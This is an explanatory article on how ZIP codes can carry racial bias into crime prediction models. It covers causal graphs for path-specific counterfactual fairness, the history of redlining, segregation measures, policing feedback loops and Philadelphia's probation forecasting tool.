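# ZIP code as a proxy for race in crime prediction, and path-specific counterfactual fairness

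## Why is a ZIP code a problem for a model that predicts crime?

Police departments, courts and prisons in the United States use statistical models to forecast crime. Some early models took a person's race as an input. Modern ones do not, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), but a footnote adds that data on where people live can be closely related to race. One example is the ZIP code, the five-digit postal code in a US address. In a segregated city, a person's ZIP code is a fairly good indicator of their race, so a model that uses ZIP codes can still produce predictions that differ by race, even if race is not an input.

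Path-specific counterfactual fairness is a family of methods for handling problems like this. Users diagram the paths through which race affects a prediction, mark some of them as unfair, and try to remove the influence of race along those paths while keeping the rest. The home ZIP code is a hard case because it carries both influences that most people would call unfair and influences that many would accept.

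### Predicting places and predicting people

In 2013 the RAND Corporation sorted police forecasting into four types: predicting where and when crimes will occur, who will offend, who will become a victim, and who committed a past crime. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* describes two broad families that emerged in practice.

Place-based prediction forecasts where police will record crime, and often when and of what type. Police departments use it mainly to decide where to send patrols. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) describes one early tool that borrowed its method from seismology. Certain property crimes tend to set off "aftershocks" of similar crimes, so the tool used the type, time and place of past incidents to map areas of raised risk.

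Person-based prediction forecasts which people will offend or face arrest. Chicago police kept a Strategic Subject List of people at high risk of shooting someone or being shot, and Los Angeles police gave people points for past offences, gang ties and contacts with officers. Both programmes ended after critical reports by inspectors general. A Salt Lake City police researcher told the National Academies workshop that person-based policing is now rare compared with place-based policing.

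Crime prediction is common outside policing. The U.S. Department of Justice found that every state appears to use some form of risk assessment, which scores how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Judges consult these scores when deciding on pretrial release and sentences, and probation and parole officers use them to set levels of supervision. Federal prisons use a tool named PATTERN to help decide who may earn early release, and FedScoop found it in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory of AI systems.

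A designer can drop the ZIP code from a person-based model, where it is one of many facts about a person, but can't drop location from a place-based model, because location is what the model forecasts. The causal methods estimate what a given person's prediction would have been if that person's race had been different, so they fit person-based models more naturally, and most of the difficulties are easiest to see in those models.

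### Recorded crime and all crime

Both families learn from recorded crime, the offences and arrests that enter police data, because nobody has a list of all the offences that people commit. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, describes a parole board analyst who wants to know which prisoners will reoffend. The analyst can collect data on rearrests and new convictions, but not on reoffending itself, because some reoffenders are never caught and some convictions are false. So the model predicts reconviction, which everyone accepts as a close enough substitute for reoffending.

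Many crimes are never reported to the police. Each year, a federal survey asks a large sample of Americans about crimes against them, including those the police never heard of. Using its results, *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimated that victims or others reported about 48% of violent victimisations and about 30% of property victimisations to the police. Reporting varied widely by crime, from three quarters of motor vehicle thefts to only about a quarter of other household thefts. Some victims did not report because they feared reprisal, thought the police could or would do nothing, or considered the matter too trivial.

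Even the survey's count of all victimisations is uncertain. In 2024 the survey used an old and a new questionnaire on random halves of its sample. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports estimates for that year of 6.7 million violent victimisations from the old questionnaire and 8.2 million from the new one. Both counts omit drug possession and other offences without a victim to interview, which enter police data largely when officers go looking for them.

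This leaves developers without a firm standard to check a model against. The computer scientist Elissa Redmiles said at the National Academies workshop that a tool may be presented as predicting someone's risk of committing a crime, but outcome data exist only for crimes known to law enforcement.

Police records distort comparisons between neighbourhoods when the chance that an offence is recorded depends on the place. If that chance were the same everywhere, every rate would be too low by the same factor, which would do little harm to comparisons. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical city where an analyst labels each resident by whether police records show an arrest. Some neighbourhoods in this city have higher arrest rates only because they have more police. A resident with no recorded arrest may have committed an offence without being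 caught.

### Three things "proxy" can mean

In these examples, race is a protected attribute, a trait on which a decision should not wrongly depend. Kusner and colleagues take the choice of protected attributes as given, and the methods do not determine which traits deserve protection. A proxy, broadly, is a variable that carries information about a protected attribute into a model that does not use the attribute itself. People who say that ZIP code is a proxy for race may mean quite different things. Tschantz compared the definitions in earlier work and concluded that no single one is correct. Three of these definitions matter for crime prediction.

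The weakest claim is that ZIP code correlates with race. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil seems to have meant this when she called it "a proxy for race in our segregated society". Correlation is easy to check, but its size depends on the population. Tschantz gives the example of a variable that has no correlation with a protected attribute across the world, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia, and a strong one in Atlanta. Whether such a variable counts as a proxy depends on where the model's buyers will use it. Correlation is also too broad a test, because nearly everything in a rich dataset correlates with race at least weakly. The gene variant behind sickle cell anaemia correlates with race, yet it would be odd to say that a doctor who tests for it to diagnose the disease is using race by proxy.

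A much stronger claim, about motive, is that somebody chose the ZIP code in order to target race. An official who wants to single out Black defendants but may not use race could insist on a ZIP code variable because it tracks race. Far more often, probably, nobody intends this. A standard learning algorithm keeps whatever improves its accuracy, and if race is associated with arrest and ZIP code with race, then ZIP code will improve accuracy and the algorithm will keep it. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, whose work Tschantz discusses, call the first case intentional proxy discrimination and the second unintentional proxy discrimination. Motive does not determine effect, since the official's scheme may fail, and a developer with no bad motive may build a model with a large racial disparity.

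Finally, the claim may be that ZIP code lies on a causal path from race: race affects where a person lives, and the address then affects something else. This differs from correlation, as an example from Tschantz shows. An employer wants to avoid workers with high medical costs and so prefers applicants who are willing to push shopping carts. Willingness to push carts predicts low medical costs quite well, but neither causes the other, because good health causes both. Willingness to push carts is therefore a proxy by the test of correlation but not by the causal test.

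Path-specific methods use the causal sense of "proxy". Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, who proposed it, define a proxy as anything downstream of the protected attribute "that we choose to label as a proxy". Many things in American life are downstream of race, so under this definition somebody still has to choose which of them to object to.

### A causal graph of the ZIP code problem

A causal graph is a diagram in which each arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly affects. Five variables are enough to set out the problem:

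- A is a person's race.
- Z is the person's home ZIP code.
- P is policing intensity in that ZIP code: how many officers patrol it, and how readily they stop and arrest people.
- C is living conditions there, such as income, work, schools and housing.
- Y is whether police records show an arrest of the person.

The arrows form two chains, which share their first link:

A → Z → P → Y

A → Z → C → Y

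Race affects a person's home ZIP code through segregated housing. The ZIP code then affects how heavily police patrol near them and the conditions they live in, and both affect their chance of having an arrest on record.

Each arrow stands for part of a structural equation, a formula that gives a variable's value from its direct causes and an unobserved background term. The graph has four:

Z = f(A, U₁)

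P = g(Z, U₂)

C = h(Z, U₃)

Y = k(P, C, U₄)

The U terms stand for everything else that matters. U₁ might include a wish to live near family, and U₄ might include luck. Tschantz suggests reading such equations as assignment statements in a computer program, which run in only one direction. If the city doubles its patrols in a ZIP code, P changes and Y may change with it, but nobody's address changes. Correlation has no direction, so an analyst who learns that someone has an arrest record can better guess that person's address, even though the arrest didn't determine where they live.

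A pathway is a chain of arrows from race to the prediction, and a mediator is a variable on that pathway between them. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a prejudiced employer turns someone down because of race, and without the job that person defaults on a loan. Race affected the default through employment, which is the mediator. In the ZIP code graph, the mediators are Z, P and C.

Leaving an arrow out of a graph is also an assumption, and usually a stronger one than including it, because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect while an arrow only allows for one. The equation for Y, for example, could give P no weight even though the graph has an arrow from P to Y. This graph has no arrow from A to Y, so it assumes that officers treat Black and white residents of the same block alike. It has no arrow from A to C, so it assumes that employers don't discriminate by race between applicants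 from the same ZIP code. It also has no arrow from C to P, although police do send patrols to places where conditions have led to more crime. All three assumptions are false in real cities, but the graph is useful because it is about the simplest one in which the ZIP code problem appears.

The model's prediction is not the same thing as Y. Developers train the model on Y, and a model that knows only a person's ZIP code will learn the average arrest rate there. That average already mixes the two routes, as some invented figures make clear:

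| ZIP code | Offences per 1,000 residents | Share of offences leading to arrest | Arrests per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| East | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| South | 200 | 10% | 20 |

The model will give people in East and South the same score, twice the score of people in North. South's score is higher because there are more offences, which in this example come from worse living conditions (the route through C). East has no more offences than North, but the police catch more of the people who commit them (the route through P). The arrest column doesn't show this difference, so an analyst needs data on P and C as well as Z, and some grounds for believing that the arrows in the causal diagram are correct.

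### Why the two routes might deserve different treatment

Many people would object to the score in East. A resident there looks riskier than a resident of North only because of where the city sends its officers. If a judge then detains the East resident because of the score, the patrol schedule has led to the detention. The objection is stronger if race influenced that schedule. The legal scholar Rashida Richardson told the National Academies workshop that marginalised minority neighbourhoods are more likely to be over-policed, which puts more of their crime on record.

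A reasonable person might think South is different. The additional offences there are real, and many of the victims presumably live nearby. There is some evidence for a link of this kind between conditions and crime. The Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (2026), a review of 62 British studies, found that deprivation and income inequality were associated with more burglary, robbery and theft, and unemployment with more violent crime. The review covers only associations, not causes. Still, a forecaster who discards everything that travels through C may be discarding true information about where people will be harmed.

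Both judgements can be disputed. Police may patrol East heavily because residents asked them to. Segregation may have caused the poor conditions in South, in which case a person there gets a higher score for a disadvantage that is partly due to race. Someone who takes that view will want to block the route through C as well.

The answer may also depend on how the prediction is used. At the same workshop, the data scientist Renée Cummings observed that a forecast carries little risk if it leads to better street lighting or a cleaned-up park, but a great deal if it leads to harassment or unconstitutional searches. Someone could consistently accept the path through C when a city is deciding where to put street lamps and reject it when a judge is deciding whom to jail, even though the graph would be the same in both cases.

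This difficulty does not arise in Kusner and colleagues' imagined city, because their graph combines socioeconomic conditions and policing practices into a single unobserved factor. When P and C are drawn separately, someone has to decide which route is unfair. Can we use path-specific counterfactual fairness to distinguish a morally troubling route through the ZIP code from an acceptable one, or only to apply a judgement that people have already made on other grounds?

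## How does past segregation get into the predictions?

Past segregation affects a model's predictions through the arrows of the causal graph, and the evidence for some arrows is stronger than for others. There is strong evidence that race and address are correlated and that violent crime differs between neighbourhoods. The evidence on how much patrols distort crime records is weaker, because researchers have mostly studied this with simulations.

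### How housing became segregated

In the 1910s, Baltimore, Atlanta, Louisville and several other cities passed racial zoning laws. The Supreme Court ruled against Louisville's law in 1917, but house deeds in many neighbourhoods contained covenants that restricted who could live there by race. Courts enforced these covenants until 1948. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) quotes the estate agents' national code of ethics from 1924, which told agents not to bring into a neighbourhood "members of any race or nationality" whose presence would clearly lower property values there.

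The federal Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), founded in 1933 during the Depression, bought and refinanced more than a million mortgages at risk of foreclosure. Between 1935 and 1940 it also mapped 239 cities and graded their neighbourhoods for lending risk, from A (safest) to D (riskiest). The maps showed D areas in red, and many people trace the word "redlining" to them, which now means denying people credit because of who lives in their neighbourhood. Race openly influenced the grades. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) gives the example of an area in Tacoma, Washington, where the surveyors wrote that it might have earned a C if Black and foreign families had not lived there.

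By 1949, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, had insured mortgages on more than a third of new US housing. But *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2022) found that, from the start, the FHA did not insure mortgages in the low-income urban neighbourhoods where the vast majority of urban Black Americans lived.

After 1950 many white families left for the suburbs. Black families followed in larger numbers after 1970, but many suburbs effectively kept them out. *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020* (Carlson, Logan and Won) describes how suburbs have used zoning to block apartments and affordable housing.

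### Did the redlining maps make segregation worse?

Aaronson and his co-authors tried to measure the effects of the HOLC maps. They combined maps of 149 cities with census data from 1910 to 2010 and compared people living within a quarter of a mile on either side of a border. The two sides already differed before HOLC drew the maps, so this comparison alone can't isolate the maps' effects. In 1930 the Black share of the population was about 6 percentage points higher on the D side of a D–C border than on the C side, and that gap had been growing.

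To deal with this, they laid a grid over each city, which gave them thousands of artificial borders that HOLC never drew. They gave the most weight to artificial borders where the gaps up to 1930 looked like the gaps at the real borders. Their estimate for a given year is the change in the gap since 1930 at the real borders, minus the change at the artificial borders.

By 1970, the gap in the Black share at the real D–C borders had risen from 6.2 to 11.3 points, an increase of 5.1. At the artificial borders, it had fallen from 5.3 points to slightly below zero, a decrease of 6.0. The estimated effect of a D grade is the difference between these two changes, 11.1 points. By 2010 the estimate had shrunk to 1.9 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Over half of the 1970 estimate comes from gaps closing at the artificial borders, so it depends heavily on whether those borders are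 a fair comparison.

Three other results support the finding:

- Some real borders seem to have been fairly arbitrary, perhaps drawn just to close a shape on the map. The two sides barely differed in 1930, but by 1970 the gap in the Black share was 9.1 points.
- Almost no Black people lived on either side of the borders between B and C areas in 1930. By 1970 the Black share was more than 8 points higher on the C side.
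- HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people. Compared with cities just below that size, cities just above it later had lower home ownership, house values and rents, and a larger Black share.

Aaronson and colleagues estimate that the maps could account for 15 to 30% of the gap in the Black share of residents between D and C neighbourhoods from 1950 to 1980, and 40% of the gap in house values. Even if they are right, most of the racial gap had other causes.

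Fishback, LaVoice and their co-authors think the HOLC maps mostly recorded divisions that already existed. They matched almost 300,000 addresses in nine of the ten largest cities to the 1930 and 1940 censuses. Over 95% of Black homeowners lived in D zones, but 92% of the homeowners there were white. In 1930, at least five years before the first map, house prices were already 9% lower on the D side of a border than on the C side, and conditions on the D side were getting worse. They conclude that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in D zones, because most Black families lived deep inside areas that met HOLC's criteria for high risk anyway.

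They also object to the artificial borders. Local estate agents helped to draw the real ones, and they may have known which neighbourhoods were about to decline. If so, the two sides of a real border would have grown more different even without a map, unlike the two sides of an artificial border with the same 1930 census figures.

Another objection is that lenders may hardly have used the maps. HOLC had made about 90% of its loans before it began the survey that produced the maps. Fishback, Rose and colleagues found that the FHA was redlining in its own way before the HOLC maps existed, and that its lending pattern changed little afterwards. Aaronson and his co-authors reply that historians disagree about how widely the maps circulated, and that thousands of property professionals helped to make them. Comparing cities near the 40,000 cutoff also avoids the problem with borders. A later presentation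 of border research, *Lasting Impact of Historical Residential Security Maps*, defends a causal effect but accepts that FHA insurance may have caused part of it.

The two groups of researchers disagree about how much one set of maps added, but both describe a housing market in which race limited where people could live and borrow. The arrow from race to ZIP code in the causal graph is therefore justified whichever group is right. Whether this history makes a pathway unfair is a moral question that the estimates can't settle.

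### How segregated are cities now?

The standard measure of segregation is the index of dissimilarity, D. It gives the percentage of either group who would have to move for every neighbourhood to have the same racial mix as the whole area:

D = 100 × ½ × Σ |bᵢ/B − wᵢ/W|

Here bᵢ and wᵢ are the numbers of Black and white residents in neighbourhood i, and B and W are the totals for the metropolitan area. A score of 0 means the groups are evenly spread, and 100 means they share no neighbourhoods.

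The isolation index measures something different, the percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhood of the average Black resident. It depends partly on how many Black people live in the area overall. Logan and Stults (2021), in *Metropolitan Segregation*, calculated both from the 2020 census, using census tracts, which usually have 3,000 to 5,000 residents:

| Metropolitan area | Black–white dissimilarity | Black isolation |
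|---|---|---|
| Detroit | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| Chicago | 73.8 | 62.8 |
| Philadelphia | 70.2 | 65.2 |
| Baltimore | 59.9 | 57.3 |
| Oakland | 52.1 | 19.6 |
| Las Vegas | 37.4 | 19.5 |
| National average | 55.2 | 40.8 |

Segregation has fallen a good deal since the 1960s and 1970s, when the national dissimilarity score was 79. Carlson and colleagues found that it is now below its 1930 level. Nearly half of the remaining segregation is between cities and their suburbs or between suburbs. But many neighbourhoods have changed little. According to *Trends and Characteristics of U.S. Metropolitan Neighborhood Integration, 2000-2020*, 63.2% of metropolitan neighbourhoods were segregated in 2000, 2010 and 2020.

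### How much does an address reveal about race?

The simplest way to guess someone's race from an address is to use the racial mix of the area. If 76% of the people in a ZIP code are Black, the method gives each resident a 76% chance of being Black. The isolation index is the average probability of being Black that the method would give Black residents if it used census tracts. The index is 76% in Detroit, so the method would work well for Black residents there, but it is only 20% in Oakland, where the method would usually get them wrong. Nationally, the average Black resident lives in a tract that is 41% Black, and the average white resident lives in one that is 9% Black. An urban ZIP code often covers several tracts, so guesses based on ZIP codes would be somewhat less accurate.

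In *Imputing Race*, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) used 267,212 small-business loans whose borrowers had stated their own race to test this method and several that use names. Every method overcounted white owners and undercounted Black owners, though the ZIP codes were for businesses, not homes.

Race is easier to predict from a surname and location together than from location alone. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described its method for doing this in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). The method starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname (73% of people named Smith, for instance, report being white and not Hispanic), then uses Bayes' theorem to adjust the probabilities for where the person lives. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) tested a method of this type on voters, using surnames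 and census blocks, which are much smaller than ZIP codes. Given a randomly chosen Black voter and a randomly chosen voter of another race, the method gave the Black voter the higher probability of being Black about 89% of the time in California and 91% in Florida, compared with 50% for random guessing. A ZIP code without a surname would presumably do worse.

But a crime model can produce a racial gap without guessing anyone's race correctly. Suppose a city has two ZIP codes, and a model gives everyone in the first a score of 20 and everyone in the second a 10. If 70% of Black residents and 20% of white residents live in the first ZIP code, the average score is 17 for Black residents and 12 for white residents. The city's dissimilarity score (D) is 50, and the racial gap of 5 points is 50% of the difference between the two ZIP codes. In any city with two areas, the racial gap in average scores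 is the difference between the areas' scores multiplied by D/100. More segregation therefore means a larger gap, even if the model gives everyone at the same address the same score.

### Neighbourhood conditions and violent crime

The gap also depends on how much crime rates differ between the areas. The sociologists Ruth Peterson and Lauren Krivo estimated in 2010 that violent crime was, on average, five times as common in Black neighbourhoods as in white ones, a figure cited in *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025).

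Uneven recording seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. If the true rates were equal, police would have to learn of violent crimes five times as often in Black neighbourhoods, for example 75% of them compared with 15%. But people report about half of all violent victimisations, and they can do so whether or not an officer is nearby. Uneven recording might still make the gap look somewhat larger or smaller than it is. This argument doesn't apply to victimless offences such as drug possession.

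Loi and his co-authors attribute the concentration of crime to segregation, redlining and disinvestment, and to the poverty and poor health that followed. Much of the research on neighbourhood conditions, including the British Home Office's review, finds only associations, but some studies try to isolate causes. Anders (2023), in *The long run effects of de jure discrimination in the credit market*, compared cities on either side of HOLC's population cutoff and found that redline mapping raised present-day crime. This finding is hard to reconcile with the view that the maps had little effect on lending.

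Mitre-Becerril (2024) studied more recent lending in 27 US cities. Because banks might lend more where crime is already falling, he looked at changes in lending that came from national trends at the banks that happened to serve each area. Burglaries, thefts and aggravated assaults fell when banks made more home loans, but car thefts rose. Lending therefore seems to reduce most of these crimes, which is evidence for the route from living conditions to recorded crime.

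### How patrols change the record

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, use a simple formula for offences that officers discover themselves. If each officer in a neighbourhood has a probability p of detecting a given crime, and there are k officers, then:

P(crime detected) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

They set p, the chance that an officer detects a given crime, at 0.5. One officer detects half of all crimes, two detect 75%, and three detect 87.5%. If residents also report 40% of crimes regardless of patrols, the share on record is 40% with no officers, 70% with one and 85% with two. Public reports reduce the effect of patrols, but neighbourhoods with more officers still have a larger share of their crime on record. The value of p is an assumption, so these percentages are not estimates for a real city.

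Arrests can be a poor measure of crime, as they were in Baltimore in 2015. Freddie Gray, a 25-year-old Black man, died that year from injuries he suffered in police custody. After the protests that followed, the police scaled back enforcement for about a month. Arrests fell, while homicides and shootings rose sharply. A model trained on arrests from that period would have gotten the trend in violence wrong.

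Officers also decide how to classify what they see. The criminologist Jeffrey Brantingham tested how much this matters by adding or removing crimes in a dataset and refitting a forecasting model. Adding 10% more crimes had a noticeable effect, but removing crimes did so only when he removed a lot of them.

Using only crimes reported by the public would not solve the problem. Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, where residents of some districts report a smaller share of crimes than residents of others. Their models predicted fewer hot spots in districts with low reporting, regardless of how much crime occurred there. In this case, the distortion leaves some victims with too little police attention.

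### How a feedback loop works

If police use crime records to decide where to patrol, and patrols add to those records, an early difference in the records can sustain itself. Suppose the North and East neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a month but, by chance, police start with 10 on record in North and 12 in East. Every month the department sends eight of its ten officers to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime and two to the other. Each officer discovers two offences a month, and nobody else reports any.

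| Time | Total on record, North | Total on record, East | East's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 12 | 55% |
| Month 1 | 14 | 28 | 67% |
| Month 2 | 18 | 44 | 71% |
| Month 3 | 22 | 60 | 73% |
| Month 12 | 58 | 204 | 78% |

East now seems to have more than three times as much crime as North, although the true numbers are equal. More data will not correct the error, because East's share of the crime in the data is approaching 80%, its share of officers.

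The result depends on how the department assigns officers. If it assigned them in proportion to recorded crime, East would keep its 55% share indefinitely, so the error would last but not grow. Reports from residents also weaken the loop. If residents of each neighbourhood reported another 40 offences a month, then under the original rule East would add 56 offences a month and North 44, and East's share would settle at 56%.

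Danielle Ensign and colleagues studied this process mathematically in 2018 using a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory in which each draw changes the odds of the next. The urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to send their one officer, then put it back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

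Let x be East's share of the balls, and let e and n be the chances that an officer discovers a crime during a day in East and North, respectively. East gains a ball with probability xe, and North gains one with probability (1 − x)n. On average, East's share changes in proportion to x(1 − x)(e − n). If e is even slightly larger than n, East's share keeps growing until it has nearly all the balls. With discovery rates of 30% in East and 20% in North, a proportional split would give East 60% of patrols, but East eventually gets almost 100%. If the rates are equal, East's share doesn't rise or fall on average, and the split depends on luck in the early draws. Ensign and her co-authors also examined versions that learn from reported crimes and proposed ways to correct the model.

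In the best-known application to a real city, a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland used a forecasting model trained on the city's records of drug crime. The model would repeatedly have sent officers to low-income and minority neighbourhoods, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. The study makes a good case that a model can reproduce past enforcement, but one would most expect this for drug crime, since police find most of it by looking for it. The results may not apply to burglary or murder.

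### The Baltimore simulation

Semsar and her co-authors asked whether predictive policing is worse than the hot-spot policing it usually replaces, which sends officers wherever recent crime has been densest. They compared PredPol, the tool based on earthquake aftershocks, with two versions of hot-spot policing, one using a month of past records and the other using at least a year.

The simulation covers 300 days, starting in January 2019. Each day, a method allocates officers across Baltimore's neighbourhoods, and the detection formula determines which of that day's crimes they discover. The discovered crimes then join the records for the next day's forecast. The researchers ran each method in eight settings: with 40 or 400 officers, with or without reports from the public, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

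PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also did best on racial fairness in most of them, with the smallest difference between Black and white neighbourhoods in average share of police in five settings and in police relative to crime in six.

However, PredPol's distribution of police across individual neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month version of hot-spot policing and three for the longer version. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol might lose its advantage in a longer simulation.

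The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the data included. PredPol increasingly sent police to Black neighbourhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults, but shifted them towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it covered all crimes. Unlike in the urn model, the bias did not grow steadily, because the pattern of real crime kept changing and sometimes led PredPol to send officers elsewhere.

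These findings count against the assumption that feedback always harms Black neighbourhoods, and against blaming predictive software for a problem that simpler methods share. But the simulation treats the city's crime database as a complete list of crimes. If police had recorded too much crime in Black neighbourhoods relative to white ones before 2019, the simulation would count the excess as real, and sending more officers to Black neighbourhoods would look proportionate. It also assumes that people report crime equally often everywhere and that patrols don't prevent any.

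In at least one randomised trial, in Los Angeles, police patrolled areas chosen by human analysts on some days and areas predicted by an aftershock model on others. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two. This is some evidence that the software didn't worsen racial disparities in arrests in the short run. The trial can't show that the underlying records were fair, since the analysts presumably used similar ones, and the researchers did not study long-term feedback.

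### Real differences in crime and the value of protection

Differences in recorded crime can reflect real differences in crime, even when feedback is possible. Loi and his co-authors, who object to some uses of predictive policing, accept that violent crime is higher in areas with larger minority populations. They also cite an argument by the philosopher Mathias Risse and the economist Richard Zeckhauser that a larger police presence can benefit minority residents by reducing crime. On this view, residents of a dangerous neighbourhood may need the extra officers sent there because of a forecast.

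The events in Baltimore offer some support. Protesters in 2015 objected to heavy surveillance and wrongful arrests, but also to slow and inadequate responses to residents' calls for help. Shootings rose when police pulled back, as one would expect if patrols had been preventing violence. This isn't proof, because looters stole large quantities of drugs from about 30 pharmacies and drug clinics during the unrest, and some people blame the thefts for the violence.

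Patrols may also prevent crime while increasing the number of offences police record. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 offences a month and police record 10% of them. The city sends more officers, offences fall to 80, and police now record 20%. Residents are safer, but recorded crime has risen from 10 to 16 offences a month, and a model trained on the record would rate the neighbourhood as more dangerous.

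## What does home location add to a prediction, and what happens when it is left out?

The simplest response to the ZIP code problem is to delete the ZIP code. Whether this works depends on how much accuracy the model loses and how much of the influence of race is removed. Deleting location can reduce accuracy very little, but other variables often still contain a good deal of information about race. The evidence comes from probation forecasts in Philadelphia, a police custody tool in England, a risk score in Florida, and a California law meant to hide race from prosecutors.

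### Philadelphia's probation forecasts

In 2005 Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department gave most of the people it supervised the same 10-to-15-minute meeting once a month. Its leaders wanted to concentrate on those most likely to commit serious crimes, so they approached criminologists at the University of Pennsylvania. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes the resulting tool. The statistician Richard Berk provided the modelling technique.

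The tool sorted new cases into three groups. High Risk meant it predicted that the person would be charged with murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime within two years. Moderate Risk meant it predicted only less serious charges, and Low Risk meant it predicted none. The department could handle only about 15% of its cases as High Risk. It also thought that missing a serious offender was worse than watching someone too closely, so the researchers tuned the model to make the second mistake more often. When they tested the third version on cases from 2001, which were not used to build it, only 21% of the High Risk cases had led to a serious charge within two years, compared with 9% of all cases.

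The technique, a random forest, combines hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by a series of questions and produces a forecast, which counts as one vote. The forecast with the most votes wins, and the department's software broke ties by choosing the higher risk.

The third version had 500 trees and 12 predictors. At each branching point, the algorithm picked three predictors at random and used whichever best separated cases with different outcomes. Barnes and Hyatt trace one path through one tree. The early questions are about the person's current age, their age when they were first in trouble for various kinds of offence, and the years since their last serious offence. The next is whether they come from one of 11 Philadelphia ZIP codes or from outside the city. After several more questions, including another about ZIP code, each branch ends with just three past cases.

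In a random forest, how much a ZIP code affects the prediction depends on the person's other characteristics. It might matter a lot for a 19-year-old with a recent robbery charge and not at all for a 50-year-old. A developer therefore can't remove its influence by adjusting the final score and has to rebuild the forest without it.

### Which versions used ZIP codes?

Published accounts disagree about how the tool used ZIP codes. Popp (2017) reported in *Black Box Justice* that the department had used them in every version and had removed data explicitly about race and wealth. But Barnes and Hyatt's list of predictors shows that the first two versions, Models A and B, used ZIP codes only to look up the average household income and house value in a person's area, while Model C used the ZIP code itself as a predictor. According to City & State Pennsylvania's *Should your race or ZIP code determine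 jail time?*, Barnes said in 2016 that the department had dropped ZIP codes from the tool that May. Popp's article, published the following year, doesn't mention this.

Some of the confusion may come from an earlier model by Berk and his colleagues, which forecast only murder and attempted murder. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees* confirms that this model used race and neighbourhood characteristics. Popp adds that the neighbourhood characteristics included the Black share of residents and the median income in the person's ZIP code. Barnes and Hyatt say the department never used the early murder models for live forecasts of incoming cases. In 2007, however, it used Berk's method to pick about 1,600 low-risk people for an experiment with lighter supervision.

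The most likely history is therefore:

| Version | Period of live use | Race as an input | Home location as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early murder model | None | Yes | Black share of residents and median income in the ZIP code |
| Model A | March 2009 to April 2010 | No | Population, average income, house value and household size in the ZIP code; distance from the city limits; whether outside the city |
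| Model B | April 2010 to November 2011 | No | Same as Model A |
| Model C | From November 2011 | No | The ZIP code itself |
| Tool after May 2016 | From May 2016 | Not reported | No ZIP code, according to Barnes |

The department told City & State Pennsylvania that it would not release a full list of risk factors without a formal records request, so outsiders could not easily check.

The researchers switched to the ZIP code itself because their census figures dated from 2000 and were becoming less useful. They also wanted a variable that would represent everything about an area, not just a few facts about it. The switch was sensible for accuracy, but it changed which causal paths from race to the prediction were open. Models A and B used rough measures of living conditions (C) but no measure of policing intensity (P), though income and house values may have been partial stand-ins for it.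 Model C used the ZIP code (Z), so its predictions could reflect anything that made recorded crime differ between ZIP codes, including the number of officers on the street.

Model C had a separate category for each of the 29 ZIP codes where the most people on probation lived, one for the rest of the city and one for everywhere outside it. Ritter (2013), in *Predicting Recidivism Risk*, noted the objection that ZIP code could be a proxy for race in a city as segregated as Philadelphia. In the same article, Barnes defended the tool by saying that two offenders with the same data values would be scored the same way, even if they came from different parts of the city. That is true, and an advantage over leaving the decision to each probation officer. But under Model C, people from different parts of the city usually couldn't have the same data values, because ZIP code was one of them.

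### How much did the ZIP code contribute?

To measure the importance of each predictor in Model C, Barnes and Hyatt replaced its values with random numbers and checked how far accuracy fell. Scrambling the number of previous jail stays reduced overall accuracy the most, by about 4.7%. ZIP code was in a strong second tier, along with current age, age at first adult offence and time since the last serious offence, so scrambling it reduced accuracy by less than that.

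This kind of test probably overstates how much deleting ZIP codes would worsen predictions. Random ZIP codes cause errors in a model that was built to use them, while a model built without them can recover some of the same information from other predictors.

The forecasts varied a lot by area. More than a quarter of the cases from ZIP code 19143, in West Philadelphia, were forecast as High Risk. Of the 29 areas, 19133, in North Philadelphia, had the lowest rate, even though it had the most probation cases per resident in the city, 203 per 1,000 between 2002 and 2007. So the model did not simply give high scores to areas with many probation cases per resident. These are raw differences, though, and some of them come from residents' ages and criminal records.

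Comparing the three versions doesn't show how much the ZIP code added either, because the researchers also changed the other predictors. On the 2001 cases, Models A, B and C made the correct forecast 60.5%, 60.0% and 57.8% of the time. Model C used the ZIP code itself and did slightly worse, but Barnes and Hyatt think the drop came from the department's request for more High Risk forecasts.

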